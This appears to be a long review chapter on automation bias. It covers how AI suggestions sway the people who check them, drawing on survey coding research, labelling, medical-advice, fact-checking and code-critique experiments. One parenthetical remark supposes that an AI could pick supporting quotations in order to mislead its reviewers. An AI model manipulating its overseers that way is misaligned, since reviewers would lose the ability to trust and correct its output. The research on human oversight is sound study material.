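Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from an initial value, the anchor, adjust it towards a more plausible one and stop too soon. They gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then not adjusted far enough. If this were the whole explanation, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor because they have less time to adjust. Four later experiments with a total of 898 participants did not find this effect.

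Another proposal is that an anchor makes people recall facts that fit it. Someone considering whether Everest is 45,500 feet high would think of thin air and climbers with oxygen masks, then base an estimate on those thoughts. A reviewer who reads "this payment looks fraudulent" might likewise notice the payment's odd features and not its ordinary ones. The idea is plausible, but psychologists have failed to reproduce one of the main results behind it.

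People may also infer that whoever asks a question knows something. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One group chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", and more of its members reported watching for longer than that. People seem to have taken the scale as a hint about what is normal. When Klein and colleagues repeated the study, they found an effect of d = 0.49, compared with 0.50 in the original.

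Such an inference can be reasonable. A doctor who asks a colleague whether a patient might have sepsis has probably seen some sign of it. The rating of an AI fact-checker that is usually right deserves a lot of weight, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. Experiments with random anchors therefore show that worthless input can sway people, but not that a reviewer who moves just as far towards an expert adviser's answer is making a mistake.

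Relying on an adviser becomes a mistake when it is less reliable on a particular case than the reviewer assumes. A reviewer who had learnt to trust the fact-checker on easy sentences, and could not tell which sentences were hard for it, would rely on it too much for those.

### Reminding people of an earlier answer

Some surveys interview the same people year after year. In dependent interviewing, the interviewer reminds the respondent of last year's answer by asking, for example, "Last time you were working as a nurse. Is that still the case?" The respondent then confirms or corrects the pre-filled answer, much as a reviewer does with an AI's suggestion.

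Survey organisations do this because asking afresh each time records changes that never happened. People describe the same job in different words, and the clerks who code these descriptions by sorting them into numbered categories put them in different ones. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, cites an early check of Swedish labour force data in which only 40% of the apparent moves between broad occupational groups were real and the rest were coding errors.

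A reminder removes many of these false changes, but it may also hide true ones, because saying "yes, still the same" is easier than remembering when something changed. Answers become more consistent in either case, so a surveyor can't judge from consistency whether the reminder helped. Jäckle and Eckman compared answers with linked records to see which version of dependent interviewing measures change and stability most accurately. In *Cumulative effects of dependent interviewing on measurement error*, Jäckle, Eggs and Trappmann (2012) followed respondents over four rounds of interviews. Over that many rounds, interviewers could repeat a mistake from the first interview as a reminder in each later one, and respondents could confirm it each time.

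### Checking another coder's work

In dependent verification, a second coder looks at the first coder's code and changes it if it seems wrong, which is very close to reviewing an AI's label. In independent verification, the second coder works without seeing the first code, and someone compares the two codes afterwards.

Lyberg writes that dependent checkers tend to leave wrong codes unchanged, and that Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, used a rule of thumb that they miss 50% of them. To measure this for the 1965 census, three especially skilled coders each coded a sample of the forms independently. The code most of them chose counted as correct. The results for an easy and a hard item in one part of the sample were as follows.

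| Item | Errors before checking | Errors after checking | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 19 of 1,147 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 80 of 548 | 53 | 34% |

The checkers removed the smallest share of errors on the harder item, which had the most errors. This is partly because the task was difficult. The three skilled coders all agreed on the industry code in only 86% of cases, so some of the "errors" were debatable, and Lyberg concedes that the figures probably exaggerate how ineffective the checking was. The study also did not have the same checkers code the same forms without seeing the first code, so it cannot show how many errors they missed because they had seen someone else's answer and how many they would have made themselves.

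More recent experiments give similar figures. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that people checking codes miss at least 50% of errors. They also report that people who walked through an area with a list of addresses added 81% of the homes missing from it. This task may be easier because an unlisted home is still visible from the street, whereas a wrong code can look as plausible as the right one.

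Lyberg and colleagues proposed four principles to explain why checkers accept too much. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) restate these principles in *Bias in the Loop* and apply them to AI suggestions in their labelling experiment.

1. People try to save mental effort. Leaving a code as it is takes less work than finding a better one.
2. They rely on shortcuts. A checker who finds the first twenty codes correct may only skim the next twenty.
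3. Liking a source, or feeling similar to it, can override reasoning. A checker may go easy on a colleague whose work she respects.
4. They expect a system to be logical and not random. A checker who sees a strange code may assume that it follows a rule she has forgotten.

These principles are plausible but too loose to predict how many errors a checker will miss or which cause matters most, and the remedy depends on the cause. Making it easier to reject a suggestion should help if checkers are saving effort, but not if they trust the source too much. Klein and colleagues provide some separate evidence on the effect of liking. People agreed more with a statement praising "a little rebellion, now and then" when they thought it came from George Washington than from Osama bin Laden, though the effect was modest (d = 0.32). Beck and colleagues did not test the expectation of logic because they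 could not observe what people assumed about the system. This expectation could matter for AI, because a reviewer who can't see how a model reached its answer may assume there was a reason for it.

### Remedies and their costs

Balanced wording is the easiest remedy. A balanced question mentions both sides, as in "Do you favour or oppose the plan?", or asks respondents to choose between two opposing statements instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews research on such questions. Balancing makes the question a little longer, and the writer has to find a fair opposite. Sometimes there isn't one, a difficulty Ericson raised about queries where only one diagnosis fits the findings.

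Rotating the order of the options is easy on a computer, but each person still favours whichever option comes first. Because different people see different options first, the bias roughly cancels out in the average. This is good enough for a poll, which only needs the average. But when a physician answers a question about one patient, or a reviewer approves one command, the bias isn't averaged out, and rotation only makes its direction random. Rotation does stop a designer from using the order to push thousands of decisions in the same direction.

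In a split ballot, each random half of the sample gets a different wording. The difference between the two halves' answers shows how much the wording matters, but not which version is better. Splitting the sample also widens the margin of error, which is about 40% larger for half a sample than for the whole. Surveyors can find many problems earlier and more cheaply by pretesting the questions on a few people, which *Questionnaire design* (2020) calls "an essential step".

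Surveyors can also change the categories. In a study of the Swedish labour force survey, only about 24% of errors in industry codes were entirely the coder's fault, and most came from the categories or the coder's reference aids. For the 1975 census, Statistics Sweden merged some occupations that coders could not tell apart and used codes for answers too vague to classify more often. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% to almost 8%, although coders also had fewer items to deal with that year. These changes make the statistics less detailed, and if coders put every doubtful answer under "not specified", the statistics would be useless.

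Lyberg also suggested having the more accurate coders code first and the less accurate ones check their work. This costs nothing, but managers resisted it. Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 10% of cases and another in 20%, and checkers from either group catch half the errors. If the weaker group codes and the stronger one checks, as is usual, 10% of the final codes are wrong. If the groups swap roles, only 5% are wrong. The same arithmetic would favour letting an AI go first wherever it is more accurate than its reviewers. But it assumes that weaker checkers catch as many errors as stronger ones, which seems doubtful when a reviewer knows much less than the AI about the subject.

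Independent verification deals most directly with the influence of the first answer. The 1960 American census had three people code each case in the sample to be checked, and the majority decided. In 1970, the American and Swedish censuses used a version that cost less, with two coders and a third only if they disagreed. Pew Research Center (2020) used independent coding to test its own categories. Three researchers coded each of 57,599 written answers, and the later coders agreed with the first 94% of the time. That figure is meaningful only because the coders worked separately. If they had all started from the same suggested code, they might have agreed even more often while making the same mistakes.

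By 1986 independent verification had more or less replaced dependent verification at Statistics Sweden, even though it cost more. If two coders disagree on one case in seven, the cheaper version of independent verification needs about 2.14 codings per case. The dependent checks of 1965 had cost a little over a fifth as much as the original coding. Independent verification is also harder to organise, because someone has to hide the first code from the second coder, and managers take longer to find out that a coder's work is getting worse.

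Independent coders can still make the same mistake. In one series of tests, an expert judged that 0.7% to 1.8% of the occupation codes chosen by the majority were wrong. Two careless coders can also outvote a careful one. For example, the instructions for coding causes of death might list code 111 for one diagnosis and then, further down, replace it with 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop reading too early will agree on 111, and the one who reads to the end will be marked wrong.

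Judge-first review applies this idea to AI without hiring a second person, by having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The reviewer then has to do the whole task, so most of the AI's time savings are lost. Whether a second full judgement is worth that time depends on how often the first one is wrong. Researchers who trained software on hand-coded survey answers found that, on a fixed budget, coding more answers once was better than coding fewer answers twice, unless coders made errors in more than about 35% to 45% of cases. That result applies to training data, where a large number of examples can make up for some wrong ones, and doesn't carry over to decisions where a single missed error does serious harm.

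## How far do AI suggestions move the people who check them?

Lyberg and colleagues drew their four principles from people who checked other people's codes, and Beck and colleagues later tested three of those principles on people who thought they were checking an AI.

### Checking an AI's reading of a table

The 2,784 participants, all crowdworkers in the United States, read tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which they had to mark correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its value chain.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves, without using an AI, which let them decide where each error went. They copied the kinds of mistake that language models had made on such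 tables.

Each person checked ten tables. In a 2 × 2 × 2 design, the researchers varied three things, with two settings each, and randomly assigned people to the eight combinations.

- Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a reading as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- For half, the first three readings were all correct. For the others, all three were wrong.
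- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, where four readings were wrong and three were right.

People who had to supply a value rejected fewer readings than people who only had to mark errors, so they let more wrong readings through but also changed fewer right ones. The abstract mentions only that the requirement "increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". Overall, the group that had to supply a value handled 68% of the readings correctly, compared with 66% in the other group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028).

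The requirement could raise accuracy while reducing corrections because accuracy counts both missed errors and needless changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that it raised the share of wrong readings people missed by 3 percentage points and lowered the share of right readings they changed by 9 points. With four wrong readings and three right ones, accuracy would rise by (3 × 9 − 4 × 3) / 7, or about 2 points. When the researchers accounted for demographics, attitudes and time spent, the gain in accuracy disappeared but the drop in corrections remained. The requirement probably changed which mistakes people made and had little effect on how many. That may be harmless in a dataset where a needless change is as bad as a missed error. It matters more in oversight, where the reviewer is there to catch errors.

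People also may not have been avoiding work. Someone who has to type the right value must find it first, and may find that the AI's value was right. But avoiding work could also have raised the score. The AI's reading of BlackBerry's table was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted the reading. Anyone who accepted it to avoid typing got it right without knowing more than the others.

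Seeing three wrong readings at the start made no detectable difference to how people treated the next seven. Participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI, or they may have judged each table on its own. The bonus had no clear effect either. It may have been too small, it may have seemed out of reach because only one person in ten could win it, or people may already have been doing their best. People spent about as long on tables with a wrong reading (54 seconds on average) as on the others (55 seconds).

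Attitudes seemed to matter more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong readings. Sceptics changed more right readings but were still more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, though they could not assign attitudes at random. Their mix of tables also favoured sceptics, since rejecting all seven readings would have scored 57% and accepting all seven 43%. With an AI that is right 19 times out of 20, the same scepticism could easily make a reviewer less accurate.

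The kind of error affected how many errors participants caught much more than any of the three experimental changes did. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule printed on the screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. A reader can find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but has to understand a rule to notice that a figure breaks it.

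Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without an AI's answer. People might have missed many of the rule errors on their own, so the 31% may reflect how hard the rules are more than any influence from the suggestion.

### Labels without a right answer

Many labelling tasks give people nothing as definite to check as a table of emissions figures. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied 410 online annotators who labelled quotations from recorded group conversations. The main set was 200 quotations from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

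A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. One group saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. The third group saw the labels already highlighted in the form.

Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, so telling people that the labels came from AI made little difference. The five annotators unanimously chose 38% of GPT-4's labels in the highlighted format, compared with 8% in the control group. When the researchers repeated the text version with Llama, an open model from Meta, the majority chose 65% of its labels.

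Annotators were slower with the suggestions, taking between 66 and 91 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 seconds without them. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions each time, which may explain the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community, but they did no better on test questions that nearly everyone had answered the same way in a trial run. Those questions were easy, so a subtler improvement or decline might not have shown up.

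The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about New Yorkers. In the control group, the majority gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. In the group that saw GPT-4's text suggestions, the majority gave it to 19, and it tied for second most common among those motives. A health department that relied on the second set of labels might publish more statistics than one that relied on the first.

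It's hard to know which set is better. Annotators who worked alone often disagreed with one another, and a person choosing from 20 labels can overlook one that fits. As with the rheumatologists' lists, some of the extra answers may be right and others wrong. The labelling experiment doesn't show whether the suggestions reminded annotators of labels they had missed or led them to go along with labels that were merely plausible.

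### Grading a model on labels it influenced

The F1 score is a common measure of how well a model's labels match people's, and it runs from 0 to 1. For a single label, it is the number of items that both the model and the people gave that label, divided by the average of the number the model gave it to and the number the people gave it to.

Schroeder and colleagues calculated a weighted version of this score. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. On one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the increases came entirely from differences in the human labels.

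An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose annotators working alone give a label to 20 of 100 quotations. Model A gives it to 30, including 10 that the annotators labeled, so its F1 is 2 × 10 / (30 + 20) = 0.40. Model B labels the same 20 quotations as the annotators, so its F1 is 1.00.

The annotators then repeat the work, this time seeing Model A's suggestions. They accept 15 of the 20 quotations that only Model A had chosen and drop 5 of the 10 that only they had chosen. Their new list has 30 quotations and shares 25 with Model A's list, but only 15 with Model B's.

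| Answer key | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by people working alone | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Labels by people who saw Model A's suggestions | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Model A now looks better than a model that matches unaided human judgement perfectly. Measuring disagreement among the annotators would not reveal the problem, because seeing the same suggestions also makes them agree more.

Testing a different model from the one that helped the annotators would reduce the problem but might not remove it. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, but only 0.44 against labels from people who had worked alone. The two models share some labeling tendencies that people don't have, so labels made with one model's help could also inflate the other's score.

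### Forms and drafts that arrive filled in

Crowdworkers may have little reason to defend their own view of a stranger's remark. People with professional training might resist AI suggestions more. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested this before chatbots were in wide use, in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. They describe their 18 participants as clinicians, although 14 were still medical students. The participants marked the medical terms in patients' notes and matched each one to a concept from a list of more than 400,000.

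In the first stage, some participants saw ten suggested concepts whenever they marked a term. This cut the median time per term from six seconds to three. When the right concept was among the ten, participants searched for other concepts only 17% of the time. On terms that the software usually could not handle, they searched more than 80% of the time, so they had a good sense of where it failed.

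For one group, the researchers also removed the right concept from some lists where the software would normally have included it. Participants searched for alternatives in 73% of these cases and got 53% of the terms right, compared with 76% for the same terms in the other groups. They seem to have judged partly by whether they expected the software to recognize a term, which is sensible but fails when a usually reliable tool makes an unusual mistake.

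In the second stage, the software marked many of the terms before the participants began. They still changed wrong labels, but they were slightly more reluctant to remove terms that the software should not have marked, and they added fewer terms of their own. In a survey afterwards, they said they had been thorough. With only three to five people in each group, these results are suggestive at best, but they point to errors of omission, which a study of accepted and rejected suggestions would miss.

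Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a similar effect with whole drafts. In a pilot on 100 hospital admissions, residents (doctors in training) edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones. Senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, though they also rated them more complete. The residents may have assumed that complete, well-written summaries were accurate.

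The number of edits is a poor guide to how well someone has checked a draft. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, the physicians sent fewer than half of the faulty drafts unedited, but Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Some physicians must therefore have edited a draft without fixing the mistake.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

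Physicians who received the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original ones. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, bad advice lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 23 points. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of helpful advice rather than harm from the errors, but the trial had no group without AI to separate the two. The training course did not make physicians immune to bad advice, and without an untrained group, the trial can't establish whether it helped.

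*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) gets around this problem. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients. A separate AI assistant suggested diagnoses during every consultation, but the physicians could see them only in a randomly selected subset. In the other consultations, the researchers could count how often physicians reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

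They did so in 38.8% of the cases where the assistant was wrong, compared with 55.8% when its suggestions were visible. The second figure alone would overstate how often physicians followed wrong advice, because the increase was 17 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). The assistant also helped physicians, who could give up to three answers, to include the right diagnosis. They did this in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The cases were difficult by design, and the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

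AI suggestions moved dermatologists in Germany much less. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 of them. The dermatologists first placed each lesion on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw where an AI placed it and could change their answer. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time. The researchers had made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

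| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Switched to the AI's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |

The AI's advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3 points when it was right and lowered it by 7 when it was wrong. The AI was right far more often, so overall they gained about one point and ended at 65%. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have scored 79%, so they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. The scoring may exaggerate this difference, because an answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong even if a hesitant dermatologist had moved towards the AI's correct answer.

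By contrast, radiologists in a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, were much less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong. The 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

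These results aren't directly comparable with those from the dermatologists. The drop in the mammography study includes the loss of good advice, as in the trial in Pakistan. The dermatologists also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more inclined to defend their own. The run of ten correct suggestions may have mattered too, even though three correct readings made no difference to the people checking emissions tables.

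The format of the advice can also change how often doctors go along with a mistake. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice from GPT-4 in several formats. Across these formats, the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 25% to 80% of cases.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

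Difficulty probably matters most, but its effect is hard to isolate. People miss more AI errors on hard items, but they would also make more errors on those items without the AI. Experience makes a task easier, and the mammography results suggest that it offers some protection against wrong advice. However, the more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. They may have been better at resisting the AI but not much better at choosing when to resist it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians gained from a model's suggestions and specialists did not, but biased output took away much of the gain. Less experienced people may therefore benefit most from AI suggestions while being least able to recognise the bad ones.

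The causal evidence for effort is better because Beck and colleagues assigned the extra work at random. The effect was small, but participants checked only ten tables, and typing a number ten times is little work. The researchers suspect that the requirement would be a greater burden in a longer task, and someone who reviews AI output for a living may check hundreds of items a day.

A favourable attitude to AI seems to make people accept more of its suggestions, both right and wrong. The dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to take its advice when it was right, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when the system was wrong. Making reviewers more trusting or more suspicious would therefore mostly replace one kind of mistake with the other.

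Doubt about a particular suggestion would be more useful, but people don't always act on it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. Some may have found it easier to accept a doubtful recommendation than to work out what was wrong with it.

Subjectivity may explain why the conversation labels shifted so much. Annotators can defend almost any reasonable label on a subjective item, so they seldom have to reject the model's choice on factual grounds. But no experiment here gave the same people both subjective and factual items with equally good suggestions. The conversation labels also came from a long list, which makes any suggestion more useful as a shortcut, so the length of the list could account for some of the apparent effect of subjectivity.

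## Which parts of an AI's advice help, and which parts mislead?

Most of the experiments described so far either showed people an AI's whole answer or withheld it. A designer can also show only some parts of the advice. Jain and colleagues split their AI fact-checker's reports into parts and showed different parts to different raters.

### Sending people the sentences the AI was unsure about

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority's judgement counted as correct. The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on demonstrations written by people.

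The AI researched and rated each sentence 50 times. The most common rating became its verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that produced that rating. If 30 attempts were usable and 24 ended in "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 80% confidence. This confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. The AI was right about 92% of the time on the 1,638 sentences above that threshold, so human raters would probably have introduced more errors than they fixed. On the 280, a majority vote of several unaided raters was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI. Combining the AI's verdicts with the human votes gave 89.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

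The gain is small because people rated only about 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using results from these same sentences. Dividing the work this way also made the next question harder, because the AI assisting the raters was now worse at the task than they were.

### What each part of the report did

The researchers ran ten versions of the experiment at the same time, with about 72 raters in each. One group worked without the AI, while the others saw various parts of its report. The figures below are for individual raters, who are less accurate than a majority vote. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the group without help.

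| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% (better) | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
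| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% (better) | About 45% (worse) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two reports with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% is not a published figure. It follows from the other two numbers in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.)

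Quotations helped raters when the AI had reached the right verdict and did no detectable harm when it had reached the wrong one. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but did a lot of damage when it was wrong. In those cases, raters who would have been right about 61% of the time on their own were right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the harm doesn't show in the overall accuracy of 69.8%.

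One likely reason is that the AI sometimes found good quotations and drew the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees only the quotations can still draw the right one. A rater who also sees "inaccurate" at the top of the report has to notice that the AI's argument fails. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotations were any good, so the experiment doesn't show that quotations are harmless when the AI has chosen them badly. (An AI could also choose them in order to mislead, which raises the question of manipulation.)

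Raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than the unaided group when the verdict was wrong, and the difference narrowly missed significance. The table therefore does not show that a verdict is safe on its own. The same is true of reasoning without a verdict.

The benefit of quotations is also less certain than the harm from verdicts with reasoning (p < 0.001). Quotations raised overall accuracy with p = 0.023, but they were one of nine displays that the researchers compared with no help. Even if none of the displays had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would produce a p-value that low. Quotations were significantly better than only two of the other displays.

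In a separate run, raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned double pay. On the sentences where the AI was wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, so raters had apparently not been trying their hardest without it. But with or without the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

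### What happened when raters got better

To test how accurate raters could be with the best display, Jain and colleagues showed the quotations to a larger group and took a majority vote on each sentence. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, two percentage points higher than combining the AI's verdicts with those of unaided raters.

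But the unaided ratings in that comparison came from the study's first wave, and raters had practised since then. In a later wave, unaided individuals reached 74.1% accuracy on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Combining the AI's verdicts with the unaided majority votes from that wave gave 90.3% accuracy, and adding the quotations raised it only to 90.5%. Practice could therefore account for about half of the two-point gain.

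Quotations did not significantly improve practised raters' scores on the 280 sentences. Those who saw the whole report, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly lower than unaided raters, who scored 74.1%. When the researchers removed the confidence figure but kept the verdicts, the difference was no longer significant.

Perhaps the quotations mostly made up for poor searching. A beginner may not know what to type into a search engine or which website to trust, and the AI did that part for them. Someone who has checked hundreds of sentences can do it without help. But a verdict may reduce a skilled rater's accuracy more than a beginner's, because the skilled rater has more correct judgements to give up. If so, a company that tests its review screen on new staff and never retests it could end up with a display that makes its experienced staff less accurate.

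### Telling people where to look

If verdicts mislead and quotations become less useful as reviewers gain practice, an AI might help more by suggesting what a reviewer should check. Recchia and colleagues tried this in their second study. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants had about 20 minutes per question to research it online.

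All participants first read an answer by GPT-4, with its reasoning, and knew that such answers were usually, but not always, right (the actual rate was 75%). Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check the answer. For a translation, one suggestion might be to look up the exact meaning of the one word that differed between the options.

The list did not help. Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Those with the list moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but just as far when it was wrong. In the first wave, with 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, where each correct answer earned a bonus, but that wave had only 39 people and slightly different instructions.

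The list itself may have been the problem, since experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's questions were likely to help a layperson's research. A better list might have worked, but an AI that can't identify the weak points in its answer will have trouble writing one.

Confidence in wrong answers grew both with and without the list. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a reader who confirms several of them may feel they have verified the whole answer. In one translation question, both options began with the same Lojban words for "At the funeral, I". Looking those words up would have shown that GPT-4 had translated them correctly, but not which option was right.

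Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, no worse than the people who had GPT-4's answer. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who had seen GPT-4's answer. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but the pattern would fit if seeing the answer raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong researchers' scores, leaving nearly everyone close to GPT-4's 75%.

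### Pointing out faults

An AI critic goes further than a list of questions by naming a specific fault in the work under review. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. For example, if a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, the model's critique might be that the kingdom is in a video game. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the planted flaws in deliberately misleading summaries about 50% more often.

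Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried the idea on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To train and test their critic, a GPT-4-family model called CriticGPT, they paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other programmers, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language used, then reviewed code like this, spending about 50 minutes on each piece. Some wrote their reviews from scratch, and others started from a review that CriticGPT had written.

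Programmers who started from CriticGPT's review wrote much more complete reviews than those who worked alone, but their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT's reviews often included trivial complaints or reports of bugs that did not exist, and the programmers' main contribution was to delete some of these. They seldom added problems that CriticGPT had missed. The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study also added fewer terms of their own when the software had marked some in advance.

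Filling in the review beforehand may have caused this, or there may have been little left to find. Either way, the result suggests that people with a critic are good at catching its false alarms but not the bugs it misses. A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also reports more false ones, so a designer has to decide how many false alarms reviewers can tolerate. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know the best balance for people who rate AI output.

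In one test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Part of the difference must come from CriticGPT singling out the worse answers. Some could also come from people agreeing with objections they would not have thought important by themselves, and the test can't separate the two effects.

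A critique clearly signals that something is wrong. Reviewers can handle a good critique better than a bare verdict because it also shows where the fault is. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted piece of the code, so a programmer could look there and judge whether the comment was right. This resembles the fact-checker's quotations, and it works as long as the fault fits into a line or two. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program.

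### Showing both sides

Survey writers balance a question by mentioning both answers. An AI can do something similar by arguing for both. In their first study, the one with the chatbot that was right 75% of the time, Recchia and colleagues had half of the participants begin by reading two short arguments by GPT-4, one for each answer. (The methods section names GPT-3.5 as the chatbot, although the introduction credits GPT-4 with the 75% accuracy.)

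People who read both arguments deferred less to the chatbot's initial answer. Someone who started out 50% confident in that answer would, on average, have ended up 74% confident after reading the arguments and 83% confident without them. Those who read the arguments also did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the planned test showed no significant benefit.

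The arguments also made people's confidence less accurate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which penalises people for being sure of wrong answers and for doubting right ones, so lower is better. The score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without. People without the arguments scored better because they confidently trusted a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. If the chatbot had been wrong more often, showing people both sides might well have led to the better score.

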